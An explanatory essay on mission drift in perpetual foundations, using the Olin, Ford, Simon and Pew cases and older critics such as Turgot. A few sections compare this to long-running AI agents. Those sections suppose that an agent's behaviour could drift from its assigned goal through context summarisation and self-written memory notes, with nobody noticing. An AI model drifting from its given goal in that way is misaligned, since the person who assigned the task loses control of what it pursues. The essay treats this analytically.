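# Time limits as a defense against mission drift, in foundations and in AI systems

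## What is mission drift, and how could a time limit prevent it?

Mission drift is the gradual movement of an institution's actual aims away from those its founders gave it. Management scholars use the term mostly for businesses with a social purpose, but people who leave large fortunes to charity also often worry that, after enough years and changes of personnel, their money will pay for something other than what they intended. Some donors, including the American industrialist John M. Olin, have responded by giving their foundations an end date, reasoning that a foundation can't drift after it closes. The same reasoning may apply to AI systems. Developers now run some that work alone for long stretches, and their behavior might also drift from their original goals.

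### How a foundation can last forever

A charitable foundation holds a fortune and gives it away over time. US tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, explains the difference in *Life cycle of a public charity/private foundation*. Public charities include churches, hospitals, schools and organizations that raise money from many sources. A private foundation typically has a single major source of money, usually one family or one company, and most private foundations make grants to other charities instead of running their own programs. The debate over mission drift mainly concerns private foundations, which do not have to persuade anyone to give them money next year.

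The fortune is held in an endowment, a stock of investments whose returns pay for the grants. How long an endowment lasts depends on the gap between what it earns and what it pays out. Suppose a foundation has $100 million, pays out 5 percent at the start of the year and earns 8 percent on the rest. It ends the year with $102.6 million. If prices have risen by 2.6 percent over the year, the foundation can buy as much as before, and it can continue this way indefinitely. If it paid out 10 percent instead, its purchasing power would shrink by about 5 percent in the year, and at that pace it would halve in 13 years.

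The 5 percent in the example comes from US law, which requires private foundations to spend a minimum each year, for most of them about 5 percent of their assets. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation that falls short owes a 30 percent tax on the amount it failed to pay out, and a further 100 percent if it doesn't make up the shortfall within 90 days of a notice. In *Perpetuity or Bust*, Mintz and Hagle, two lawyers at the MacArthur Foundation, trace the rule to a 1969 tax act. Congress first set the rate at 6 percent and lowered it to 5 in 1976, partly as a political compromise and partly so that a foundation could meet the requirement and still keep the real value of its assets. A foundation may not manage this, since a 2020 study that Mintz and Hagle summarize put the chance of earning more than 5 percent a year at only slightly better than even.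 Still, the rule makes it feasible for a foundation to last forever, and the law sets no maximum age. Senator Gore proposed a 25-year limit for every foundation during the 1969 debate, but the Senate voted it down, and Congress has not seriously considered such a limit since.

A perpetual foundation is one that its founder or board intends to last forever. Legal control lies with its trustees (some foundations call them directors), who approve the grants, oversee the investments and hire the staff. The founder usually picks the first board from relatives, friends and advisers. After that, most boards are self-perpetuating, meaning the sitting members choose their successors. A foundation has no shareholders or voters who could choose someone else.

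Donor intent is what the founder wanted the money used for. The charter, the legal document that creates the foundation, often defines it only loosely. Mintz and Hagle cite a 2020 study by Katie Smith Milway and William Galligan of the governing documents of the 50 largest US private foundations, which found that boards have more freedom than they may realize. Some founders leave no instructions at all. For *Limited Life Foundations* (2009), a study for the Urban Institute, Ostrower interviewed the head of one such foundation's board, who described its trustees as "governed by his likes and dislikes." In such a foundation, donor intent exists mainly in the memory of people who knew the donor.

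The alternative to perpetuity is a limited-life foundation, which plans to spend all its money and close by a certain date or event. Philanthropists also call this "spending down" or "sunsetting." *More Foundations Opt for Planned Lifespans and Spend-Down Strategies* (Dale, 2025) puts the usual span at five to 20 years. Some foundations set an end date from the start, some begin as perpetual and later change course, and others plan to close a set number of years after a death. The Gates Foundation had planned to close 20 years after its founders died, but in 2025 it announced that it would close by 2045 instead.

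Only a minority of foundations choose a limited life. In Ostrower's 2003 survey of about 850 staffed foundations, 650 planned to be perpetual and 70 planned to close. Dale reports newer figures, but only for family foundations. The share actively spending down rose from 9 to 13 percent in five years, and more than 28 percent were considering it. Donors choose a limited life for several reasons, including the wish to see results while they are alive, but Ostrower's interviewees most often cited fear of drift.

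### What counts as drift

Writers on organizations define mission drift differently. *Mission Change in Nonprofit Organizations*, an encyclopedia entry, defines mission change as a shift in an organization's fundamental public purpose and lists "mission drift" as a synonym, so the term covers any such change, planned or not. *Anchors Aweigh*, by Grimes, Williams and Zhao, defines drift as a discontinuity that outsiders perceive between what an organization does and what they take it to be. One of its examples of conduct that looks out of character is the Walt Disney Company's release of an adult-themed film, *Trenchcoat*, which drew criticism in the early 1980s. But a single film can upset an audience without any change in what the company is trying to do. This report uses "mission drift" to mean a change in an organization's aims, whether or not anyone notices, because that is what a donor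 deciding how to leave a fortune has to fear.

Microfinance organizations, which make small loans to people whom banks ignore, are a clearer case. Grimes and colleagues cite research showing that some of these lenders began making larger loans, which moved them toward wealthier clients and away from the people they had claimed to help. A lender can make this shift gradually, through loans that are each sensible. *Mission Drift What Leads and How to Avoid*, a study of organizations that combine a business with a social aim, likewise describes drift as usually not a conscious choice.

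Drift is easy to confuse with incompetence, because both produce grants that the founder would have regretted. Suppose a founder wanted tuberculosis cured. If the foundation's trustees pick weak laboratories and the research goes nowhere, they still share the founder's aim, and better advice would help them pursue it. If they come to prefer funding conferences on global health in general, they have drifted, and better advice may improve the conferences but won't bring them back to curing tuberculosis. A practical test for telling drift from incompetence is to ask what the trustees themselves would count as a success.

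The line between drift and a deliberate, authorized change of purpose is harder to draw. A living founder may have a change of heart, or a board may choose another disease once tuberculosis is gone, as its charter requires. The IRS lists changes of mission and purpose among a foundation's ordinary dealings with it, alongside applying for tax exemption and filing annual returns. These changes aren't drift, because someone with the right to change the purpose did so openly. But many boards have the power to amend their own founding documents, so a board that has already drifted can vote to make its new direction official, and the paperwork will look the same as for a legitimate change. To tell the two apart, one also has to ask whether the founder gave the board that power, and for what circumstances.

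### The argument for an end date

Donors and trustees who favor a time limit rarely explain their reasoning in full. The argument below is a rough reconstruction from what they do say.

1. The people who knew the founder know the founder's aims best.
2. Those people die or retire, and others take their seats.
3. The newcomers hold other aims, and they choose successors who share them.
4. Nobody outside the institution corrects them.
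5. It is worse for the money to serve those other aims than for the institution to close early.

Therefore the institution should end before the newcomers prevail.

The first four premises are empirical, and evidence could show any of them to be false. The fifth is a judgment of value.

Nobody disputes the second premise. The first is plausible, particularly where the founder wrote little down, but it is weaker than it looks because a person can know a founder's aims well and not share them. One donor in Ostrower's study had planned a perpetual foundation but changed his plan when his children turned out to have no interest in his causes.

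The argument depends most on the third premise. Ostrower's interviewees were sure of it. One donor spoke of foundations "captured" by trustees who ignore the donor's intent, and the head of another board had the milder worry that "trustees change their minds." In a press article that Atlantic Philanthropies reposted, the lawyer Richard L. Fox describes the fear that grants will stray further with each generation and that control will eventually pass to people outside the family. Capture requires newcomers with an agenda, but generational straying can happen even if everyone means well, because each board passes on a slightly imperfect copy of what it received and the small errors add up. Either mechanism would be enough for the argument. But most of the people quoted had already decided to close their foundations, and their conviction doesn't show how often or how fast drift happens.

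The fourth premise, that nobody outside a foundation corrects it, is false for money but close to true for purposes. The tax agency checks whether a foundation spends enough on charity, and the penalties are heavy, but they do not depend on whether the founder would have liked the grants. If anyone has the job of checking that, it is the state attorney general. Mintz and Hagle advise a board that wants to depart substantially from evidence of donor intent to consult that official "in appropriate cases," which leaves much to the board's own judgment. Congress passed the act of 1969 in reaction to what it saw as abuses, but the act imposed rules on all foundations and did not return any of them to its founder's wishes. The premise is therefore too strong as stated, though the argument would work almost as well if it claimed only that hardly anybody corrects foundations.

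A reader can accept all four of these and still reject the conclusion. An old complaint against perpetual foundations, the opposite of the donors' complaint, is that they let the wishes of a long-dead founder (the "dead hand") govern money that the living need. On that view, a board that adapts the mission to current needs is doing its job. The fifth premise also has to outweigh whatever good the foundation would have done in the years it gives up.

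An end date limits how many times control of a foundation can change hands and leaves less money for later trustees to redirect, though it doesn't make any trustee more faithful. If trustees serve for about 15 years and the foundation closes 20 years after its founder's death, the board is replaced once or twice instead of endlessly. The money shrinks slowly, however. An endowment of $100 million that earns 8 percent and pays out equal sums over 20 years can give away about $10.2 million at the end of each year, roughly double the usual rate, and still have about $68 million halfway through. A board that drifts early therefore controls most of the fortune, so the case for a time limit is strongest where drift is slow to begin. It also depends on the board respecting the closing date.

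### Why an AI agent raises a similar question

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI agent as an AI that can, with little or no human oversight, plan how to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or taking actions on the web. Most current agents are built around a language model, which is a program that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. An agent's behavior at a given moment depends on its weights, its context and, in many systems, its persistent memory.

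A model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network connect, and so how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training, which repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples, from inference, in which the model applies what it learned to new input. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed during inference, so an agent three weeks into a job normally has the same weights it started with, unless its developer has trained the model further or replaced it with another. If the agent's behavior has changed over those weeks, the cause is usually something other than the weights.

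The context is the text the model can read while it works. It includes the instructions, the documents the agent has opened, the results of its actions and everything it has written so far. Each new piece of output is added to the context and influences the next, so an early misreading can lead to later ones. The context also has a maximum length, so on a long job the surrounding software has to drop or summarize the older parts. The original instruction may then remain only as a paraphrase, or as a few lines among thousands of pages of later material.

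Persistent memory is the set of notes or records that an agent keeps from one session to the next, usually in files or a database outside the model. When a session ends, its context disappears, but the notes remain, and the next session starts by reading some of them. In many systems the agent decides what to record and writes the notes itself, so a mistaken summary of the task can persist after the session that produced it.

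An agent that runs for weeks therefore has something like a succession problem, even though its weights stay the same. The person who assigned the task is roughly in the founder's position. Later stages of the work depend on what earlier stages passed down, much as a new trustee depends on the minutes and on older colleagues. With little human oversight, there may be nobody to notice a gradual change. Goal drift is the movement of an AI system's behavior away from its given goal as it operates. The counterpart of closing a foundation would be a time limit on the run followed by a reset, in which someone stops the system and restarts it from a stored earlier state.

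Whether an end date is a good defense against mission drift depends on why and how often boards change their purposes, and on whether the change is always a loss. It also depends on what a foundation gives up by closing early, and on who can make a board keep to a date it would rather ignore. It is uncertain whether AI agents drift at all over long runs. If they do, it is also uncertain whether a reset removes the drift or the agent's notes carry it into the next run, and how far lessons from foundations apply to a system that someone can copy and restart at will.

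## What did John M. Olin conclude from the Ford Foundation?

The Ford Foundation was Olin's main example of a foundation that had departed from its founder's values. The carmaker Henry Ford and his son Edsel created it in 1936. Forty years later, Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, resigned from its board with a letter complaining that its staff had forgotten what they owed to capitalism. Many conservative donors took the letter as proof that a perpetual foundation will eventually turn against its founder.

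Most accounts of the episode come from people with a stake in that conclusion. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of mostly conservative donors, and the Capital Research Center, a conservative research group, both campaign to protect donor intent. Joel Fleishman, a law professor at Duke University and former foundation executive, wrote about Ford to defend perpetual foundations.

### How the Ford family gave up control

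According to *Ford Foundation Is Established* (Place, 2023), Edsel Ford started the foundation with $25,000 and told reporters that its scope was small and would probably stay small. The first trustees were Edsel and two men who had worked for the Ford Motor Company, one as secretary and treasurer and the other as lawyer. Until 1950 the foundation gave away about $1 million a year, mostly to Detroit institutions that the family already supported, including the Henry Ford Hospital, the Detroit Institute of Arts and Greenfield Village, an open-air history museum.

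Taxes played a large part in the founding. A federal act of 1935 had raised the estate tax to 70 percent on estates above $50 million, and much of the Fords' wealth was in the family's company. To pay the tax, the heirs would have had to sell shares to outsiders and might have lost control of the company. Bequests to charity were exempt. Cutlip, a historian of public relations, notes that the shares that went to the foundation were nonvoting, which meant they carried a claim on profits but no say in running the company. The family could therefore give away a large part of the company's value untaxed and keep the voting shares. This makes the founders' intentions hard to infer from the gift, because they had good reason to make it whatever the foundation later did with the money.

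The Ford Foundation's charter gives little guidance on what to fund. *Protecting Your Legacy*, a Philanthropy Roundtable guidebook for donors (Florino and Bass, 2020), quotes the charter's stated purpose as spending money on "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare." That would cover a hospital in Detroit, a crop research station in Asia or a law firm that sues polluters.

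Edsel died in 1943 and Henry in 1947, and their bequests, which Place puts at $474 million, made the foundation the largest in the United States. Henry Ford II, its president since his father's death, then gave most of the board's votes to people outside the family. Donor-intent advocates disagree about when. Martin Morse Wooster, who wrote a book on donor intent, reports in the Capital Research Center's *Joel Fleishman Muddies the Waters of Philanthropic History* (2018) that Ford signed a document renouncing control in 1948, and that he and his brother Benson then had two votes on a board of 16. The Capital Research Center's *Ford Abandons Detroit* places it in the 1950s. According to both articles, he gave up control willingly. He told a congressional committee in 1952 that with so much money at stake it would "hardly be right for one family" to decide how to spend it.

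Ford also appointed a committee under H. Rowan Gaither, a San Francisco lawyer, to work out what the foundation should do. Place lists the new aims as world peace, freedom and democracy, stable economies, better education, and a better understanding of human conduct. The foundation moved its headquarters to New York in 1953. Ford gave up the chair in 1956 but remained a trustee for another 20 years.

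### What Henry Ford II wrote in 1976

By the early 1970s, Henry Ford II regretted giving up his family's control of the foundation. *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation* (Fleishman, 2018) quotes a 1973 interview in which he blamed himself for "being so stupid as a young kid" and said that the family had lost control as soon as the board began to grow. In the same interview, he still praised Gaither's report.

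The foundation and the family also quarreled that year over the Henry Ford Hospital, which served poor patients in Detroit and was short of money. Both articles from the Capital Research Center take the story from a family history by Peter Collier and David Horowitz. Benson Ford asked the foundation for help several times without success. When Henry Ford II asked, the foundation's president, McGeorge Bundy, answered that hospitals were not part of its program. After Ford's wife lobbied Bundy and a fellow trustee supported the request, the foundation gave $100 million, which Bundy described as a final grant. Another trustee later asked whether any other hospital had received as much.

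Soon afterward, the foundation itself ran short of money. Winfrey (1977), in *Mid life crisis at the Ford*, reported that its assets had fallen from $3.1 billion to $1.7 billion in 12 months, because the stock market dropped after years in which the foundation had spent far more than its income. Ford was a perpetual foundation, but its trustees considered closing it for lack of money, not for fear of mission drift. They chose instead to cut its staff and budget nearly in half.

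Ford sent his resignation to the other trustees on December 11, 1976. In a passage that made the front page of the *New York Times* a month later, he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that it was "hard to discern recognition of this fact in anything the foundation does." He thought the universities it supported understood this even less. He denied being a "hard-headed tycoon" who took everyone in philanthropy for a socialist. He wrote that he wanted the trustees and staff to examine their obligations to the economic system and consider how the foundation might "strengthen and improve its progenitor."

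Ford praised the foundation's "magnificent record of achievement" in the letter, but he also criticized how it was run. He complained that it was tackling as many problems as it had 10 or 15 years earlier on half the income, and so was probably tackling some of them badly. He thought that large institutions tend to turn inward over time, and he saw a "not invented here" attitude among the staff. Better management could have addressed these complaints. Only the passage on capitalism concerns the foundation's aims, and even there Ford appealed to the economic system, not to anything his father or grandfather had wanted.

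Winfrey found that the letter had no lasting effect inside the foundation. Many officers thought Ford should have stayed on the board if he felt so strongly. In his annual review, Bundy praised him for broadening the board, which had kept it from doing only what Henry Ford liked.

### What Olin decided

Olin had turned his father's gunpowder mill into a large chemical and munitions company. The foundation he set up in 1953 made conventional gifts for its first two decades, many of them to Cornell, his old university. In 1969, while he was on Cornell's board, armed students took over its student union. A few years later he redirected the foundation to the defense of free enterprise and limited government. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *How spend-down can work for ideological giving* quotes him as saying he wanted to use his fortune "to help preserve the system which made its accumulation possible."

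Those words explain the foundation's purpose but not its end date. The main source for the end date is James Piereson, the foundation's executive director from 1985 to 2005, whose account of Olin's reasoning, from around 2002, appears in the Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Insider’s Guide to Spend Down*. Olin noticed that the Ford Foundation had alienated Henry Ford II while he was still on its board. If that could happen with a family member present, Olin thought, his own foundation would probably fall "under the sway of people who did not share his principles." He therefore told his trustees to spend all the money within their working lifetimes. Most of them were business associates about a generation younger than he was, so he expected the foundation to outlive him by perhaps 25 years.

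Olin's inference is weaker than it looks, because his foundation was already less exposed to drift than the Ford Foundation. Ford had lost his influence by giving away the family's votes, and the founders had never told the board what the money was for. Olin had given his foundation a definite purpose and picked the trustees himself.

It is also uncertain how much the Ford letter mattered to Olin. Fleishman relies on Piereson for the story, and the historian Benjamin Soskis, in Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords*, takes nearly identical sentences from Olin's biographer. The familiar account may therefore rest on one man's testimony, and Piereson became executive director three years after Olin died. The Philanthropy Roundtable's articles also differ. *How spend-down can work for ideological giving* lists the resignation as one of two things that prompted the decision, while *Sunsetting*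 claims only that it strengthened the decision.

Olin had several other reasons. He expected the government to regulate foundations more heavily after the tax act of 1969. He also wanted to change opinion about economics soon, and he saw little use in a permanent foundation if he couldn't correct the problems in front of him. And he admired Julius Rosenwald, the head of Sears, Roebuck, who had paid for thousands of schools for Black children in the segregated South. Rosenwald required his fund to close within 25 years of his death, and it closed in 1948, nine years early. According to Florino and Bass, he believed that donors should deal with the problems of their own generation and leave later problems to the judgment of later generations. That reasoning is close to the "dead hand" complaint, but Olin borrowed Rosenwald's time limit largely to make sure that his own views would govern his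 money for as long as it lasted.

Olin didn't write the time limit into the foundation's documents. Sommerfeld (2001), in *‘National Review’: Sunset for Olin Fund*, reports that he instead let staff and trustees know that the foundation should close once he and his chosen successors were gone. Later accounts make this sound more formal. National Review (2005) wrote that he "stipulated" it, and Piereson called it something "our donor required," though the USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy's *James Piereson* quotes Piereson calling it a "wish" that Olin left with the trustees. The limit depended on the trustees choosing to honor that wish, which they did.

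Olin died in 1982 and left the foundation about $50 million. He left a similar sum to his wife, with whatever remained at her death to go to the foundation, so the trustees couldn't plan to close while she lived. When she died in 1993, the foundation received another $100 million. The board agreed that December to spend everything within 10 to 15 years, and it sped up the spending after the foundation's president, William E. Simon, died in 2000. By then the foundation was spending about $20 million a year, or roughly 20 percent of its assets, four times the legal minimum. It closed in 2005, 23 years after Olin's death. Piereson planned for some multi-year grants to continue after the closing, perhaps through a small trust, and he admitted that one could call this an extension of the foundation's life.

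By Piereson's account, the foundation stayed on its mission throughout, even though some trustees joined after Olin's death. Its grants went to conservative research institutes such as the Heritage Foundation and to law school programs that taught judges and students to apply economics to law. Piereson credits the time limit, because with it there was "never any temptation to depart from the mission." But the foundation also had a clear purpose, a hand-picked board and a president who shared the donor's politics. We can't tell from its record which of these kept it on its mission, or whether it would have drifted if it had stayed open.

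### How the example spread

Simon's own foundation is the clearest case of influence. Simon, a former US Treasury Secretary, was already an Olin trustee when Olin chose him as president of the Olin Foundation in 1977, weeks after the Ford letter became public. He held the post until his death. His family foundation, which he had had since 1967, began with no specific mission and no staff.

In 1997 Simon started to plan for his foundation's future. His seven children and three outsiders, including Piereson, formed a new board, and the foundation adopted a more specific mission statement. Simon wanted all grantmaking to end within his children's lifetimes. "I don't want it around after my children are deceased or have lost interest," he told a reporter in 1998. His son Bill Simon Jr. later told the Philanthropy Roundtable that the aim was always to preserve donor intent, and that his father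 had talked to the family about both Olin and Henry Ford's resignation. Simon had watched his children work together as adults, but he said that he loved his grandchildren and didn't know them. The children ran the foundation for 23 years after his death and closed it at the end of 2023.

Simon, like Olin, tied his time limit to the people he trusted rather than to a number of years. Both men trusted people whose views they had been able to judge for themselves, and wanted the money spent before anyone else took charge. The boards of the Earhart Foundation and the Avi Chai Foundation followed the same reasoning without instructions from their donors. They decided to close when they saw that the next trustees would never have known the founder.

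Other foundations' closures are weaker evidence of Ford's influence. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Right Is Disarming in Philanthropy’s War of Ideas* lists the Searle Freedom Trust with Olin and Simon among conservative foundations that chose to spend everything. But it also names Atlantic Philanthropies, on the left, whose donor Chuck Feeney wanted above all to give his money away during his lifetime. The article warns conservatives that the trend will probably leave the right with fewer assets than the left in the long run. That is a serious drawback for a donor who wants a cause to prosper for a century, and not only to ensure that his own money is used for it.

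### Did the Ford Foundation drift?

Fleishman calls the conservative reading of the Ford Foundation's history a myth. His main objection is that a foundation can depart from donor intent only if the donor expressed one, and the Fords never did. He adds that Henry Ford II was behind most of the changes. Ford appointed the committee that wrote the new mission and played a dominant part in choosing the foundation's senior officers. Fleishman attributes his resignation to "donor remorse," the regret of someone who has given something away and can't get it back. He also says Ford never stormed out of a board meeting, though a Detroit newspaper was still reporting in 2003 that he had.

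The evidence supports Fleishman on who led the changes and how Ford left, though Ford's letter was less friendly than Fleishman suggests. Time magazine quoted Ford in January 1977 as writing that the foundation had been "a cause of frustration and sometimes plain irritation" as well as of pride. Fleishman also argues that Ford would not have stayed for so many years if his disagreements had mattered more to him than the foundation's achievements. This is unconvincing because a trustee may also stay in the hope of winning the argument.

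Wooster replies that a founder's conduct reveals his intentions even when his charter doesn't. Henry Ford gave away $37.6 million in his lifetime, about a third of his income, and most of his support went to the hospital, Greenfield Village and its museum. Wooster argues that the foundation disregarded Ford's known wishes when it refused to help the hospital, an episode Fleishman leaves out. The Capital Research Center adds that the foundation's grants to Detroit organizations had shrunk to $698,000 a year by 2005.

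Other advocates of donor intent concede more. Florino and Bass include the Ford story among cases where others disregarded a donor's wishes, but they also call it "donor neglect," because the founders left no clear directions. Adam Meyerson, the president of the Philanthropy Roundtable, used the same phrase. Fleishman uses it to argue that if the founders neglected to state an intent, nobody can accuse the foundation of departing from it. That goes too far, because a founder can have firm wishes and fail to write them down, and a board that knows of them and ignores them has drifted in the sense that donors fear. In Ford's case, it is hard to say what those wishes were.

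The conservative reading is strongest when the foundation is judged against its founders' own giving. A local charity became a worldwide one that gave its home city very little for decades. But Henry Ford II, the founders' heir and the head of the foundation, began that change openly, so it looks more like an authorized change of purpose than like drift. The charter is so broad that grants for civil rights satisfy it as well as grants for a museum do. The aims that the foundation adopted around 1950 don't settle the matter either, since they include freedom, democracy and stable economies but do not mention private enterprise.

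Even Ford's letter could be read in opposite ways. In a 2015 essay, Darren Walker, then the foundation's president, quoted its phrase "creature of capitalism" to support a new focus on inequality. As Inside Philanthropy explains, Walker argued that the foundation would strengthen capitalism by spreading its benefits more widely. Ford had probably hoped for something else, but his words don't rule out Walker's reading.

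In 2019 the Ford Foundation's board elected Henry Ford III, a grandson of Henry Ford II and the first family member to hold a seat since 1976. The foundation's announcement described its independence as a deliberate process that Henry Ford II had guided. It also noted that the foundation had given $125 million to help Detroit out of bankruptcy and was spending more than $30 million a year in and around the city. In *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended their estrangement*, Walker and Ford (2024) wrote of a full recommitment to Detroit. Both had an interest in presenting the reconciliation favorably, since Walker was still the foundation's president and his co-author, Edsel B. Ford II, is Henry Ford III's father.

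The return counts a little against Olin's conclusion. A perpetual foundation renewed its ties to its founders' city after four decades, which would have been impossible if the trustees had closed it in the 1970s. But the family regained only one seat, not control, and the new trustee endorsed the foundation's work on inequality. The foundation therefore reconciled with the Fords without adopting the cause Henry Ford II had urged in his letter. Its leaders still appeal to the standard from his time as chairman. The Art of Association's *Heather Gerken is Flipping the Script at the Ford Foundation* reports that Gerken, who succeeded Walker, has invoked a 1950 trustees' report that defined the foundation's purpose as advancing the ideals of democracy.

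### What the case can prove

Because the original purpose was so vague, the Ford case can't show that a perpetual board will disobey its founder. It is better evidence that a founder's family can lose control of the foundation. If Wooster's date is right, the family gave up its majority within about a year of Henry Ford's death, and the grandson who gave it up then spent years on a board he couldn't control. A donor who cares how later trustees use the money has good reason to worry about losing control this way.

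Olin's remedy probably would not have helped the Fords, however. A limit of 25 years from Henry Ford's death would have closed the foundation in 1972. By then it had funded a voter registration drive in Cleveland and grants to former aides of Robert F. Kennedy, the two expenditures that, according to Winfrey, Bundy admitted had looked too political. A limit tied to people who had known the founders would have let the foundation run even longer, since Henry Ford II knew both of them and served until 1976. The family lost control through a decision Henry Ford II made early on, when he still had the authority to refuse. A written purpose or a family majority on the board would have addressed the problem more directly than an end date.

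The Pew Charitable Trusts, a group of seven family trusts, are better evidence for Olin's fear. J. Howard Pew founded one of them in 1957 with a charter to teach Americans about "the evils of bureaucracy" and the values of a free market. For a time the trusts supported conservative and libertarian groups. Florino and Bass report that this support disappeared as the founders died and professional staff gained influence, and they quote a trade magazine that found the trusts had dropped almost all their right-wing grants by 1991. Florino and Bass are advocates here too, but Pew stated his purpose plainly enough that readers can compare it with what the trusts later funded.

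## Why do perpetual institutions change their purpose, and is the change always a fault?

The Pew trusts dropped a purpose that J. Howard Pew had put in writing, but this could have happened without anyone planning it. Sociologists have studied for more than a century how organizations full of sincere people come to pursue goals other than their stated ones, and most of the mechanisms they describe can also operate in a foundation with no closing date.

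### How new trustees and staff change the aims

A self-perpetuating board can correct a departure from the founder's aim only while most of its members still hold that aim. Suppose a board consists of nine friends of the founder and replaces one of them every two years. The others choose each new member for wealth, connections or expertise, and don't ask closely what the candidate thinks of the founder's cause. After ten years, newcomers hold five of the nine seats. If those five share a different aim, they can outvote the remaining friends and choose every trustee from then on. A later majority is unlikely to return to the founder's aim, since it could prefer any of a great many other causes.

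Whether a foundation drifts depends heavily on how carefully its sitting trustees recruit new ones. The Olin Foundation took in new trustees after its founder's death, and by Piereson's account it kept to its mission, so turnover alone doesn't produce drift. Family control doesn't prevent drift either. Heather Higgins, who makes the case for time limits in the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?*, notes that John D. Rockefeller's son ran the family's foundation and held different views from his father.

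Professional staff bring the standards of their profession with them. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argue that professionals make the organizations in a field more alike because they have had similar training and belong to the same networks. For example, a program officer might run a founder's scheme for small rural schools. If education specialists decide that such schools teach badly, the officer will hear this at every conference, where nobody speaks for the founder, and may one day need a job from those specialists. The specialists may have good evidence, so the officer may be right to listen, and the influence of staff is therefore hard to classify as a fault.

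Even trustees who want to obey the founder have to interpret the founder's words. Higgins imagines a donor who wants to strengthen the nation and believes immigration strengthens it. Later trustees who believe the opposite could spend his money on restricting immigration and still cite his stated purpose. Precise instructions avoid this problem, but they go out of date. Benjamin Franklin left Boston £1,000 to lend at 5 percent interest to young married craftsmen who had served an apprenticeship. According to Time's *For Young Artificers*, apprentices gradually disappeared and the fund ran out of people to lend to. Anyone who then wanted to follow Franklin's wishes had to decide whether he had cared most about apprentices, young workers or Boston.

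### How an institution becomes its own purpose

In *Political Parties* (1911), the German sociologist Robert Michels studied socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats. The German party promised to overturn the social order, but it also had offices, funds and paid officials, which it would lose if the government suppressed it. Michels argued that this risk made its leaders cautious, and that the organization had turned from a means into an end.

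Robert Merton, in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), described a similar change in the way officials treat rules. They first follow a rule because it serves a purpose, and after enough practice they follow it for its own sake. Merton called this the displacement of goals. One of his examples is Bernt Balchen, the pilot who flew Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Officials refused Balchen US citizenship because he hadn't lived in the country for five continuous years. He had left to go to Antarctica with an American expedition.

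Of all a foundation's means, the endowment is the most likely to become an end in itself. Julius Rosenwald, whose time limit Olin admired, sat on the board of the Rockefeller Foundation and had watched other trustees at work. In a 1928 letter to the trustees of his own fund, he wrote that trustees of large funds want to conserve the principal and "often favor adding to it from surplus income." Peter Ascoli, his grandson and biographer, quotes the letter in the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald's Crusade*.

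State laws can encourage foundations to spend slowly. Galle (2016), in *Pay It Forward?*, reports that in more than a dozen US states the law presumes that managers have failed in their duty if they spend more than about 7 percent of the assets in a year. He finds that foundations in states with new laws of this kind slowed their spending significantly. But he attributes most of the low spending to terms that donors themselves agreed with their foundations, so a board that guards its endowment may be doing what the founder asked rather than drifting from its purpose.

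In *Fondation*, his 1757 article for the *Encyclopédie*, the French economist Turgot gives a clear example of institutions putting their survival ahead of their purpose. Many old hospitals lived on fixed money payments that had lost most of their value to inflation. A pound had once meant 12 ounces of silver, but by his time it bought less than a seventy-third of that. He wrote that a hospital in this position got rid of sickbeds but went on supporting its chaplains.

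Organizations also change their aims to please people whose support they need. Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is the classic study. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to develop a poor region with dams, electricity and better farming. To win local support, the agency gave established farm organizations and agricultural colleges a large say in its farm program. Selznick found that the agency came to side with the better-off farmers those groups represented, even against another federal agency trying to help poor tenants.

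More recent management research, *The Governance of Social Enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014), warns of a similar danger, that businesses with a social purpose can lose sight of their mission in the effort to earn revenue. A private foundation is less exposed because it doesn't need anyone's money, though its trustees may still care what newspapers, grant recipients and other foundations think of them.

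These pressures would matter less if somebody outside could hold the institution to its purpose, but state attorneys general seldom do. A living donor has more influence, as Galle shows in his account of donor-advised funds. The donor gives money to a sponsoring charity and keeps only the right to advise on its use, but the sponsor follows the advice because it wants more donations. A dead founder lacks this influence because he can't withhold future gifts. Turgot didn't think inspectors could take the founder's place. He expected them to be too idle to expose idle staff and to take a share of corrupt staff's gains, so they would need inspectors of their own.

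New trustees, professional staff and loose wording tend to move an institution away from its founder's aim. But attachment to rules, jobs and capital tends to keep it doing what it already does, even after the reason has gone. Olin worried about drift, while an older group of critics worried more about institutions that failed to change.

### The case against the dead hand

"Dead hand" translates *mortmain*, a medieval legal term for the ownership of land by religious communities. As Catholic Answers explains, the law regarded monks as civilly dead because of their vows but treated their community as an owner that never died. Critics of perpetual foundations later borrowed the phrase for long-dead founders. English courts limited how long the dead could control family wealth. Higgins describes their 17th-century Rule against Perpetuities, which restricted most private trusts to roughly 80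 to 100 years. Charitable trusts were exempt, so a founder could control money left to a cause for far longer than money left to grandchildren.

Turgot wanted to discourage new charitable endowments and abolish many old ones. His first argument is that founders, however kind, can't foresee what their charities will do. He claims, for example, that free food from convents made poverty worse in Spain and parts of Italy by rewarding idleness. This evidence is weak, since poor countries would probably have more almsgiving even if the alms did no harm.

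His next argument is one Olin could have made. He writes that founders deceive themselves if they expect to pass on their zeal from age to age. He contrasts the horror of someone entering a hospital ward for the first time with the indifference of the attendants, who are so used to the ward that they chat among the dying. A guaranteed income makes this indifference worse, because the staff no longer have to earn it.

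Turgot argues that even if a foundation was useful at the start and its founder had somehow prevented all neglect, its permanence would still be a serious defect, because needs change. Europe was full of leper hospitals, although leprosy had almost disappeared. He thought they survived because some people profited from them, the public was slow to notice that they were useless, and closing them took a long time even after that. Olin would have considered a foundation that never changed a complete success, but Turgot thought it would probably do harm in the end. His objection would apply equally to a method that held an AI system to its first instructions forever.

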